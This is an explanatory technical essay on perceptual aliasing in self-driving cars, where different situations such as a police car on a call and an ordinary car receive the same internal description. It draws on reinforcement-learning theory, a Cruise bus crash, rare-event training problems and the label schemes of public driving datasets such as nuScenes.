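# Perceptual aliasing in autonomous vehicles: when situations that differ in safety look the same to the car

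## What perceptual aliasing is and where a driving system can lose a distinction

Perceptual aliasing is a fault in which a machine gives the same internal description to two or more situations that need different actions. In a self-driving car, sensors and software produce the description, and the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, works only from it. The planner therefore cannot take into account anything the description leaves out.

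Two cars of the same model might come up behind a self-driving car on a California street at the same speed. One belongs to a commuter. The other is a police car on a call, and it differs from the commuter's car only in its paint, its siren and its lit red lamp. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21806* (2024) requires other drivers to yield the right of way when an authorised emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and at least one lit red lamp visible from 1,000 feet ahead. They have no such duty to the commuter.

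A self-driving system needs to register what a police car is doing as well as what it is, because a patrol car driving back to the station is ordinary traffic. California's *Vehicle Code section 21055* lists the occasions that count as emergency use, including an emergency call, a rescue and the pursuit of a suspect, and forbids using the siren at other times.

### Where the term comes from

The term perceptual aliasing comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) studied a simulated robot that handled coloured blocks and could attend to only two places at a time, each picked out by a marker. The robot perceived the world only as a string of 20 bits. Two different piles of blocks could produce the same string because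 the markers rested on parts that looked alike. One pile could also produce several strings, depending on where the markers were. Whitehead and Ballard called this many-to-many mapping between states of the world and internal states perceptual aliasing. A function P takes a world state s and a sensor configuration c and returns an internal state, P(s, c). The case that matters most on the road is P(s₁, c₁) = P(s₂, c₂), where s₁ and s₂ are different situations.

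Their worked example is a corridor of seven positions, s₀ to s₆, with a goal at the end. The agent moves left or right and earns 5,000 points at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.8. Position s₂ is five steps from the goal, so it is worth 5,000 × 0.8⁴ = 2,048. Position s₅ is two steps away and is worth 4,000. If the sensors merge s₂ and s₅ into one internal state, the learner gives that state a value between the two. Stepping back from s₃ then looks attractive, because the merged state often leads to a position one step from the goal. But the step back leads to s₂, which is farther from the goal. The learner repeatedly drifts away from the best policy and partly recovers, without ever settling.

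The merged positions in this example caused damage because their values differed, even though the right move in both was to go right. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, used a stricter definition, in which the indistinguishable situations must "require different responses from the system". Chrisman's illustration is a robot that can see only forward and may or may not have a battery charger behind it. Whether it should back up depends on whether the charger is there, which it cannot see. The stricter definition suits road safety better, since a planner that treats two situations alike does no harm if they deserve the same treatment. Neither paper is about cars or shows how often the problem arises in traffic, but they supply a definition precise enough to apply to driving.

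### From sensors to steering

A driverless car carries several kinds of sensor because each registers something different. Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the text of a street sign. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to track speed, and it works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors this way and calls the combination indispensable. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built its business on that combination, so it is not a neutral judge of whether cameras alone would be enough.

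Microphones get less attention. Waymo (2024) described a sixth-generation vehicle with 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and an array of external microphones, and Waymo (2026) announced that this generation had begun driverless operation. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* cites the company as saying that the car can often hear a siren, and tell which way it is travelling, before the cameras can detect the vehicle.

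Lidar and radar barely help a driving system distinguish the two cars on the California street. A roof light bar adds only a few points to the lidar outline, and unmarked police cars don't have one. The system has to rely almost entirely on its cameras and microphones to tell the two cars apart.

Software then turns the readings into a representation, the description of the scene that the car uses to choose its actions. In the textbook design, a detector finds objects and gives each one a box and a label from a fixed list. A tracker links the boxes over time to give each object a path and a speed. A prediction step estimates where each object will go, a planner chooses the car's movement, and a controller works the steering and brakes. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes the aim of perception as a conceptual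 representation that captures the facts relevant to the task. Developers therefore have to choose the relevant facts beforehand or let training determine them.

The stages of this chain are less distinct in newer systems. Waymo has replaced many small modules with a few large models, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what passes between them. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same flow, from sensor data through objects and embeddings to driving actions. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo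 and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the language-model half is close to what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe, and the fusion encoder is Waymo's addition.

Embeddings are long lists of numbers whose meaning is determined by training. They can carry a difference that the detector has no label for. For example, a car with a lit lamp may have a different embedding from the same car with the lamp off, even if the detector labels both only as "car", but this isn't guaranteed.

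The danger from a lost distinction depends on whether a human is also watching the road. Driver assistance, Level 2 on the industry's scale, steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times, and a driver who hears a siren can pull over even if the software has not detected it. An automated driving system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system needs no such human as long as it stays within set conditions. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the German transport minister, lists these conditions as the type of road, the speed range and the environment. A Level 5 system is not limited to set conditions.

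A driverless car may still have remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it advice or information. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving goes further and requires "technical oversight". *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) explains that this is a natural person who can approve certain manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off, though the car must be able to operate without that person's permanent supervision. Someone in this role can supply a missing distinction. But if the person helps only when the car sends a request, classifying the police car as just "car" would not trigger one.

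### Four places where the difference can vanish

Aliasing can happen at the first stage, in the sensor readings. Suppose a self-driving car has no microphones, and a police car comes up behind it with its red lamp lit. The camera, lidar and radar readings are the same whether the siren is on or off, but Section 21806 requires the car to yield only if the siren is sounding. Software that receives only those readings cannot distinguish the two cases, and a short proof shows that this is true for any amount of training data. Adding a microphone restores the distinction. Without one, the designers can at best choose an action that is tolerable in both cases, such as yielding to every lit red lamp and accepting some needless stops.

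A distinction can also be lost when the readings differ but the label scheme, the list of categories available to annotators and detectors, has no separate categories for them. If the list is car, truck, bus, pedestrian and cyclist, the police car and the commuter's car are both labelled "car", and a child of six and an adult at a kerb are both labelled "pedestrian". The annotators and the detector have applied the list correctly, and a benchmark that uses the same list will score the output as correct. A longer list helps only if it separates the situations that need to be told apart. The public dataset nuScenes has a label for police vehicles, but that label on its own doesn't distinguish a police car on a call from one on its way back to the station.

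Learned features are harder to inspect. A network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the final output, and training tends to keep in them the information that helped reduce the training error. A difference that seldom affected that error can disappear from these numbers, even if it is obvious in the image. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with the lanes around it physically clear. Features that capture only shape and free space would describe this scene much as they describe a parked car with room to pass. In Waymo's design, the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo offers this as an illustration, without figures on how reliably the signal arrives or what the fusion encoder would have done without it, but it does show that Waymo's engineers consider geometry alone inadequate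 for describing some scenes.

The last point at which a driving system can lose a distinction is when its software condenses what it has registered into a summary for the planner. On 23 March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which InsideEVs quotes, the software registered both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. From then on the software relied on its prediction that the hidden front section would keep moving, and it assumed that the rear section would move with it. The bus was braking, and the car began to slow too late.

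In engineering terms, this crash was a prediction failure. It was also a case of perceptual aliasing, because while the bus was braking, the planner received a description that fitted a bus pulling away. The aliasing was temporary, since the car did start to brake, so the descriptions of the two situations differed again at some point, but too late to prevent the crash.

A summary can also lose a difference by covering too little time. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* explains that a memory window longer than the task needs makes the number of internal states grow exponentially, while a shorter one reintroduces hidden state. Suppose a police car's flashing lamp alternates between half a second lit and half a second dark, and the system looks back only 0.3 seconds. For 0.2 seconds of every second, the whole window falls in the dark phase, and the system's record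 of a police car on a call is the same as its record of one with its lamp off.

Czarnecki and Salay's list of seven sources of perceptual uncertainty includes much of what is described here. It includes vague concepts and disagreements among labellers, which concern the label scheme; hidden objects and limited range, which concern the sensor reading; and uncertainty about what the model learned, which concerns the features. The list stops at perception's estimate of the scene, so it does not cover how a later prediction step may change that estimate. Aliasing also differs from uncertainty, because a system can report uncertainty with a low confidence score, but it may label a police car "car" with 99 per cent confidence and be correct.

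### Failures that resemble aliasing

When a pedestrian is clear in the camera image but the detector produces no box, the error is a missed detection. The literal definition of aliasing would also cover this case, because the system describes the road with the pedestrian the same way as an empty road. But that reading would extend the term to most perception errors, and missed detections and aliasing need different fixes. A detector that misses some pedestrians already has a category for them and needs to detect them more reliably. A label scheme with no label for a lit police lamp will describe a car with one the same way as a car without one, even if the detector never misses a vehicle.

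Random sensor noise differs from aliasing because averaging repeated readings can reduce it. A radar might put a car's speed at 49, then 51, then 50 kilometres per hour. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average over n readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not help with merged situations, because the system produces the same description for each of them every time.

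A car can also represent a scene correctly and still drive badly, in which case better sensors and finer labels would not help. For example, its representation may include a police car approaching from behind with its siren on, but the planner may still hold its lane because its rules give too little weight to yielding.

Aliasing can be distinguished from such planning errors by checking whether the system had different descriptions of the two situations when it acted. If it did, the fault lies in a later stage of processing. If the descriptions were the same, and the detector had not simply missed the object, the fault is aliasing, and the next step is to find where the distinction was lost. The timing matters because in cases like the bus, the software had the right information a few seconds before it acted.

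It is often hard to tell from outside a car whether its description of a scene has lost a distinction. If the car yields to police cars on a call but drives on in front of commuters, with everything else equal, its descriptions of the two must differ. If it treats them alike, the description may lack the distinction or the planner may ignore it, and finding out which requires the vehicle's logs or knowledge of its design. Embeddings are long lists of numbers, and two of them are almost never exactly equal, so they should count as different only if the planner can use the difference.

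### When merging is right

Most merging is harmless, and a good deal of it is necessary, but it becomes a fault when the merged situations require different actions. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that aliasing "can be a blessing or a curse", because a well-chosen mapping collapses a vast number of irrelevant variations into a few internal states. They call an internal state consistent if one decision is the best for every situation it represents and has the same value in all of them. A driving system should treat a red hatchback and a blue one alike, because learning separately how to follow each colour of car would take far more data and not improve its driving. Yet it cannot discard colour altogether, because colour helps it recognise the red lamp on a police car.

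Sometimes a rule requires a car to treat people alike. The German ethics commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, in accidents that a car can no longer avoid. Commission member Christoph Lütge, in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, based the ban on human dignity, under which a car must not choose between a child and an older person. Germany's 2021 law adopted the rule. Kriebitz, Max, and Lütge point out that the law does not define a personal characteristic, so it leaves open whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone obeying the traffic rules.

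German traffic rules give a car reason to distinguish children from adults. Paragraph 3(2a) of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013) requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The ethics commission's fifth rule also calls for driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A car that cannot tell a child from an adult can meet such a duty only by driving past every pedestrian as if past a child. This duty is compatible with the ban on using personal characteristics if the ban applies to the choice of whom to hit and still lets the car record age for the ordinary driving that comes before. The wording of the 2021 law supports this reading, since it excludes personal characteristics from that choice.

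A difference between two situations has safety significance if it changes the risk that somebody gets hurt. It has legal or moral significance if it changes how the car ought to treat somebody. The braking bus mattered only for safety. A child at the kerb matters in both ways, since a child may run out without looking and the law also requires special care. The police car matters mainly for legal reasons, because a driverless car that keeps its lane at a steady speed in front of one may hit nobody but still break the law and delay an officer on an urgent call. Crash statistics will include mergers like the one that led to the bus collision, but will miss most of the occasions on which a car failed to make way for a siren.

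## Theory: why more data on common cases does not separate merged situations

A planner that receives the same representation for two situations has to treat them alike, and this sets a lower limit on its expected loss. The proof is short. Suppose situations s₁ and s₂ both produce the representation z, and that when z arrives the situation is s₁ with probability p and s₂ with probability 1 − p. Let L(s, a) be the loss, meaning the harm or cost of taking action a in situation s. The planner picks a from z alone, so it takes the same action in both situations, and its expected loss is

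p L(s₁, a) + (1 − p) L(s₂, a).

The planner can do no better than pick the action that makes this sum smallest. That smallest value is the loss floor, F:

F = minₐ [p L(s₁, a) + (1 − p) L(s₂, a)].

Choosing actions at random cannot bring the expected loss below that of the best single action, because the expected loss of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' expected losses, and an average is never smaller than its smallest value.

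A planner that could distinguish the situations would take the best action in each, for an expected loss of p minₐ L(s₁, a) + (1 − p) minₐ L(s₂, a). This is never more than F, and the difference is the expected loss added by merging the situations. The difference is zero when one action is best in both, so a car can represent red and blue hatchbacks the same way without increasing its expected loss.

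Training data affect the calculation only through the estimate of p. With n independent examples, the typical error of that estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The floor depends on the true p and the losses, which do not change with n. With unlimited data, the planner can reach the floor but cannot go below it, regardless of the learning algorithm or the size of the network. Extra examples of the rare situation do not help either if they produce the same z as the common one.

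### Emergency vehicles at 718 to 1

The public dataset nuScenes contains 687 labelled emergency vehicles and 493,322 labelled cars. Suppose that a representation describes all of them as "car", and that the counts estimate how often a self-driving car meets each kind. The estimate is rough because the labels include parked vehicles and do not show which emergency vehicles were on a call. The odds against an emergency vehicle are about 718 to 1, and p is about 0.14 per cent.

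Let M be the loss from missing an emergency and N the loss from a needless yield, and let correct choices have zero loss. The average loss per encounter is pM if the car always carries on and (1 − p)N if it always yields. Always yielding is therefore better only if M/N is greater than (1 − p)/p, so a missed emergency must be more than 718 times as bad as a needless yield.

If the loss from a missed emergency (M) is 100 times the loss from a needless yield (N), the best policy is never to yield. The car then ignores all of the roughly 1,391 emergency vehicles in a million encounters, at an average loss of 0.139N per encounter. If the examples in the dataset were independent, they would be enough to estimate p to within about 0.005 percentage points. A hundred times as many would narrow that to 0.0005 points, and the car would still ignore every emergency vehicle. A better estimate of p can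 change the decision only when M/N is close to 718, and it would reduce the loss little there because the two policies have nearly the same average loss.

A new cue changes the result immediately. Suppose the car has microphones that report a siren 1,000 times as often when the vehicle is an emergency vehicle as when it is not. A report then multiplies the odds that it is an emergency vehicle by 1,000, from 1:718 to about 1.39:1, which is a probability of about 58 per cent. Yielding is then the better choice if a missed emergency is more than about 0.72 times as bad as a needless yield.

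If the microphones register a siren for 90 per cent of emergency vehicles and falsely for 0.09 per cent of cars, and M is again 100N, the floor on the average loss also falls, from 0.139N to about 0.015N. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the emergency vehicles that the microphones miss.

Even a weak cue, one only ten times as likely with an emergency vehicle as without one, can justify yielding. It raises the probability of an emergency vehicle to only about 1.4 per cent, but that is enough if failing to yield to one is 100 times as bad as yielding unnecessarily. If the perception system passed on only the most probable label, "car", the planner would not get the probability it needs to make this decision.

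### How one merger distorts neighbouring states

Driving decisions affect later ones, so a learner that values each state by what follows it can spread the error from merged states to states it can tell apart. Whitehead and Ballard's corridor has only eight states, including the goal, so this effect can be calculated by hand. With full information, the values rise steadily towards the goal: 2,048 at s₂, 2,560 at s₃, 3,200 at s₄, 4,000 at s₅ and 5,000 at s₆.

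Now suppose s₂ and s₅ share one internal state, m, and the agent always moves right while the learner estimates the values. The agent passes through m twice on each trip, once at s₂ and once at s₅. The first visit leads to s₃ and the second to s₆. The learner averages the two, so V(m) = ½ × 0.8 × V(s₃) + ½ × 0.8 × 5,000. Moving right from s₄ leads to s₅, which is also m, so V(s₄) = 0.8 V(m) and V(s₃) = 0.64 V(m). Solving these equations gives V(m) ≈ 2,688.

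The same equations give s₄ a value of about 2,151, far below its true value of 3,200, even though no other position shares its internal state. At s₃ the agent therefore steps back, to a state it values at 2,688, rather than forward, to one it values at 2,151. Once it does so regularly, it reaches s₅ less often, V(m) falls towards the value of s₂, and the agent no longer prefers to step back. It then moves right again, V(m) rises, and further trials only repeat the cycle.

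Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyse this kind of error for a modern family of methods. In actor-critic learning an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates the reward that will follow, which guides the actor's training. For a critic that receives only the actor's internal state, the error has an upper bound made of four terms:

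error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias.

The learning error, ε_td, shrinks as K^(−1/4), where K is the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The term ε_app arises because the critic can represent only a limited set of functions, and ε_shift arises because the states it samples don't match the states it uses to estimate later rewards. The aliasing term, ε_alias, measures how far the probabilities of the possible situations given the internal state differ from those given the full history, and it does not contain K.

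Lambrechts and colleagues also give an example where the error can be calculated exactly, whereas an upper bound only limits how large it could be. An agent stands at one of two labelled doors, with a treasure behind the left and a tiger behind the right, and both rooms are dark. It earns one point per step forever in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger room. If the agent always enters and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, the left door has a value of 9 and the right door 0. If the agent also starts equally often in each of the four places, a critic that receives only the observation "dark" inside the rooms values both rooms at 5. It therefore values both doors at 4.5 and cannot learn that the left one is better, even though the labels on the doors are visible.

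The paper's remedy is an asymmetric critic, which also receives the true state during training, since a simulator can provide it. This removes the aliasing term, although another error term in the actor's training may grow. It solves the door example because the agent can see which door it faces when it has to choose. For a driverless car without microphones, a critic that receives information about the siren can improve training, but on the road the actor still receives only camera, lidar and radar readings, so the loss floor still applies.

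### Memory, belief and choosing where to look

Two situations that look the same now may have looked different a moment ago, so memory can help distinguish them. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot going from an office to a printer. It may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require moves in opposite directions. If it always makes the same move in a hall, it may never reach the printer, and its average journey is infinitely long. The best policy without memory is to go east with probability about 0.59 and west with probability about 0.41. Randomness helps here because the robot can try again after each wrong move, but a car that has just blocked an ambulance may not get another try.

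Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, put numbers on a similar case. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that has to act without seeing the full state. Their agent starts at random in one of four positions on a line, two on each side of a goal, and each attempted move succeeds half the time. It can see how far away the goal is but not on which side. An agent that moves left or right at random, without memory, needs 10 steps on average. An agent with memory needs about 4.74, because it can make a trial move and infer its side from whether the goal gets nearer. With a full view the average over the four starts is 3 steps. (The paper prints 4, which is the average for the two outer positions alone.)

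Konsta and colleagues then keep the number of observations at two but move the boundary between them, so that the agent sees which side it is on but not how far it has to go. Even without memory, the agent performs as well as it does with a full view, because it only needs to know the side to choose a direction. Similarly, replacing the label "car" with "small car" and "large car" would not distinguish a police car on a call from other cars of its size.

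Finding the best boundaries is hard in general. Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether a given number of observations is enough to reach a given level of performance. For agents without memory, an algorithm can decide this, but it still takes a lot of computation.

A belief state is a compact form of memory. It is a list of the possible hidden situations with a probability for each, and the system updates it at every step by Bayes' rule:

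b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here b is the old belief, T is the probability that situation s becomes s′ after action a, O is the probability of the new observation o in situation s′, and the results are scaled to sum to one. Several weak observations can together produce a strong belief. If the odds start at 718 to 1 against an approaching emergency vehicle, and a driver ahead is five times as likely to pull over when one is approaching as when none is, then four drivers pulling over one after another raise the probability to about 47 per cent, and a fifth raises it to about 81 per cent. Real drivers copy one another, so their moves are not independent evidence and the true figures would be lower.

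More data can separate merged situations when the system learns from sequences of observations instead of single ones. In *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023), Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues built an algorithm that maps an unknown network of places, several of which look identical. It allows each observation to come from several hidden places and uses the sequence of moves and observations to learn how those places connect. More data separate the places because different things happen before and after them. The loss floor still holds, but z is now the whole history, and two histories differ more often than two single observations. The situations stay merged if their histories are also the same or if the system keeps too little of them. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note that just storing recent observations does not scale when the clue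 lies far in the past. This is one reason to use belief states or recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward.

A system can also gather the missing information. Whitehead and Ballard's block-handling agent changed its attention four times after every physical action and collected a different internal state each time. It then acted on the state with the highest estimated return. If that estimate proved too high, the algorithm treated the state as possibly merging several situations and set its value to zero. After enough trials, the agent relied on states that identified the situation and learned where to look for them.

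The method assumes that at least one such view exists and that the world contains no chance, so any return lower than predicted is a sign of merging. Traffic fits the no-chance assumption poorly. Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a gentler test, which marked down states whose returns varied a lot. It worked badly because the situations behind one internal state do not occur equally often, so even a badly mixed state can show little variation. If "car" merged two situations that occurred at a ratio of 718 to 1, it would look like a very consistent category.

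### When the readings differ but the network merges them

When the sensor readings contain the difference but the network discards it, a planner with access to the raw readings has a loss floor at or below that of a planner with only the network's features. Better training can in principle close any gap between the two floors. This leaves the question of why ordinary training may fail to do so.

*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) shows that small networks can merge situations even when their inputs are clearly different. The experiment used a maze with three decision points, each with its own distinct code. From the start, the agent went to one of two places, where the best move was the same but the rewards differed. El Asri and Trischler trained two common types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, with a method that adjusts the probabilities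 of actions directly. The LSTM failed to learn the best route in 14 of 50 runs and the GRU in 10. In a failed run that they examined, the internal states for the two places quickly became almost identical. When they changed the rewards so that the two places needed different moves, failures fell to 0 for the LSTM and 4 for the GRU.

This is partly reassuring, since the networks mostly separated places that needed different actions. But in a version of the maze with two-part actions, the network failed more often when the best actions in the two places began the same way. It failed in 5 of 50 runs when those actions differed from the start, in 15 when they shared only the first part, and in 46 when they were identical. On the road, the right response to a police car on a call may also begin like the response to a commuter's car.

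Training a network to estimate the value of each action worked better, because the two places had different values. Networks without recurrence never failed. These were tiny networks in a toy maze, so the failure rates don't apply to driving software. But they show that a network can fail to represent a clear difference in its input.

Averaging the training loss over all examples adds to the problem. The usual loss for labels, cross-entropy, is −ln q for each example, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that could not distinguish the two kinds of vehicle in the nuScenes counts would minimise its average loss by giving every vehicle a 0.14 per cent probability of being an emergency vehicle. Learning the distinction perfectly would reduce that loss from about 0.0105 to zero. For two equally common classes, the loss would fall from 0.693 to zero,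 a reduction about 66 times as large. If training stops early or the network is too small to represent every distinction, it is most likely to miss those that have little effect on the average loss.

Developers can give each rare example more weight. At a weight of 718, the 687 emergency vehicles count as much as all the cars. But the network then trains repeatedly on the same few vehicles and may memorise them. The probabilities it gives to emergency vehicles are also far too high until someone corrects them for the true frequency.

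### Rare events and the heavy tail

A shortage of rare examples also makes the training signal noisy. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) is named for the difficulty that safety-critical events are rare while the space of possible driving situations is enormous. The preprint (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the mathematics. A network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which changing its parameters would improve its performance, which it estimates by averaging over examples. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples carry useful information, and the contributions of the rest average out to zero. Keeping the rest in the average adds noise without changing the expected gradient. If the contributions are of similar size in both groups, the variance is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with only the informative examples.

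For the 687 emergency vehicles, 1/ρ is about 719, and for events that make up one example in a million, it is a million. The assumption about size fits best early in training, when a network's parameters are still close to random. A trained network makes only small errors on ordinary cars, so the noise from those cars should shrink too. The theorem therefore explains why the rare distinction is slow to learn, but does not show that the network can never learn it. Ten times as many recordings in the same proportions would help, because they would include about 6,870 emergency vehicles, but adding only recordings of ordinary cars would not.

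Liu and Feng's first remedy is to train on the informative events, which they note someone must first identify. Crashes alone are not enough, because near misses show what went right. Aliasing makes the search harder, because a developer cannot search the fleet's logs for vehicles with lit police lamps if the software recorded them all as "car". Whitehead and Ballard described the same circular problem, in which an agent needs a good representation to learn the task but needs to know the task to learn a good representation.

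Philip Koopman, a longtime self-driving safety engineer, has a different reason to doubt that more driving will be enough. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) compares two worlds in which a test car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind occurs about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second world there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing then reveals only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing could be ineffective when the risk has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare events together carry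 much of it.

Waymo's fleet has since passed 200 million driverless miles. Over that distance, the fleet would have met each kind of surprise about twice in the first world, and about 200 of the 100,000 kinds in the second. Nobody knows which world is closer to real traffic, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide. The tail consists of particular combinations, such as a police car with one broken lamp behind a lorry in heavy rain. Ordinary encounters with police cars and ambulances are not part of it, because any large fleet has them regularly.

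Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example that combines ordinary things: a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A list of detected objects is the same in both cases. A network may train on thousands of people, poles and stop signs without learning that the contact between pole and ground matters.

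If the sensors give the same readings for two situations, the car cannot learn to tell them apart, no matter how often it encounters both. Koopman therefore goes too far in concluding that any mistake not caused by defective equipment is by definition a case of too little training.

### Why test scores can hide the loss

When common cases dominate a test set, failures on rare cases barely lower the overall score, so it gives developers little warning. A classifier that labels every vehicle in the nuScenes counts "car" is right 99.86 per cent of the time. A random sample of 1,000 of these vehicles would contain one or two emergency vehicles on average, and about one such sample in four would contain none. To measure a detection rate of around 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 140 independent emergency vehicles, which would require a random sample of about 100,000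 vehicles.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, makes the same point about driving behaviour, using the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds nothing happens, so random tests of normal driving can consist almost entirely of safe cases. Testers can instead concentrate on the dangerous distances and speeds, then correct for how often they occur. They can also score each class separately, so that emergency vehicles count as much as cars. Both methods work only if somebody has already named the dangerous case.

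### How common data can help

The best reply to this pessimism is that a network can reuse features learned from common cases to recognise rare ones. A network that interprets the brake lights, indicators and traffic signals in ordinary traffic needs features for whether a lamp is lit, what colour it is and whether it flashes. If these features already separate a police car on a call from one with its lamps off, the network only needs the rare examples to learn which action the features call for. That takes far fewer examples than learning to detect lamps.

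The reply is sound if the difference reaches the sensors, some common task also depends on it, and there are enough rare examples to connect it with the right action. The output must also be able to express the difference, since a planner that receives only "car" cannot use good features from earlier in the network. Predicting what other road users will do is a promising common task. Drivers move aside for a siren, for example, so training a network to predict their movements favors representing the emergency vehicle even where the car's own correct action is unchanged. El Asri and Trischler's value-trained networks represented places differently for a similar reason.

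Common data can also have the opposite effect and make merged situations harder to separate. If nearly every example rewards a network for following cars in the same way regardless of their paint and fittings, more examples strengthen its tendency to ignore both. Which effect is stronger for a given class can't be determined from theory and has to be measured.

Engineers with access to the software can test whether the sensors or the software merged two situations. For example, they can train one small classifier to recognise lit police lights from the raw sensor readings and another to recognise them from the planner's input. If only the first succeeds, the software has discarded the difference, and new labels or better training may restore it. If both fail, the sensors are the more likely cause, although the classifiers may also have had too few police cars to learn from.

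## Public datasets and benchmarks: which distinctions are labelled and how well detectors learn them

The distinctions a detector can learn depend first on the label scheme, and nuScenes has one of the more detailed schemes among public datasets. nuTonomy, now Motional, recorded its 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, in Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object and gave it one of 23 classes. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists 493,322 cars, 638 police vehicles, 49 ambulances, 208,240 adults and 2,066 children.

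These are counts of boxes, and one vehicle can have many. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective from the team behind the dataset, reports that annotators labelled two frames per second. A vehicle that stays in view for a whole scene therefore has about 40 boxes. The 49 ambulance boxes could show as few as two ambulances, and the 638 police boxes as few as 16 police vehicles. The true numbers are probably higher, because most vehicles leave the view sooner. Even so, these 687 boxes give a network much less variety to train on than 687 separate vehicles would.

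### What the labels separate

Researchers compare their detectors on the nuScenes detection task, which uses only ten classes. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020) report in *nuScenes* that the task leaves out police vehicles, ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs, which are marked "void". It groups children, police officers and construction workers with all other adults as "pedestrian". They explain that some classes had only a handful of annotations, so they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000.

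A benchmark needs enough examples of a class to produce a stable score, and 687 boxes are few. But the threshold does not explain every choice, because pushable and pullable objects, such as shopping trolleys and wheeled bins, have 24,605 boxes and are also void. The rule also merges classes without regard to whether a car should drive differently around them.

Merging children into the "pedestrian" class causes aliasing because the labels no longer distinguish them from other pedestrians. It also hides how well detectors find children, who make up 0.9 per cent of the boxes in the merged class. A detector could miss every child and still find more than 99 per cent of pedestrians.

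Dropping a class can be worse, because ordinary detector training treats objects outside the class list as background and tends to suppress their features (Ding, Zhang and Eskandarian, 2023, *SalienDet*). A detector that fully suppressed an ambulance's features would draw no box around it, which would be a missed detection rather than aliasing. But an ambulance looks enough like a van or a lorry that most detectors will probably still box it as one of those.

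Ding and colleagues studied the detection of unknown objects using nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled camera images. Before training, they merged emergency vehicles into the class "car", only to shorten the class list. nuImages is one of the few public datasets that record whether an emergency vehicle's lights are flashing. Fong and colleagues call this label helpful for self-driving cars and say they know of no study that trains a network to predict it.

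That label matters because a vehicle's type does not show whether it is on a call. In the main nuScenes dataset, the only activity labels for a vehicle are moving, stopped and parked. The recording cars carried cameras, lidar and radar but no microphones, so nobody can add a siren label afterwards. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) comes closer by defining an emergency vehicle as one with "lights and sirens that, when active, gains right-of-way in all situations", but the category also covers such vehicles when their lights and sirens are off.

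The frames in nuImages can't always show whether a light is flashing, even though the dataset has a label for it. Each labelled image comes with six earlier and six later frames, at two frames per second, so a lamp that flashes exactly twice a second would look either lit or dark in all thirteen.

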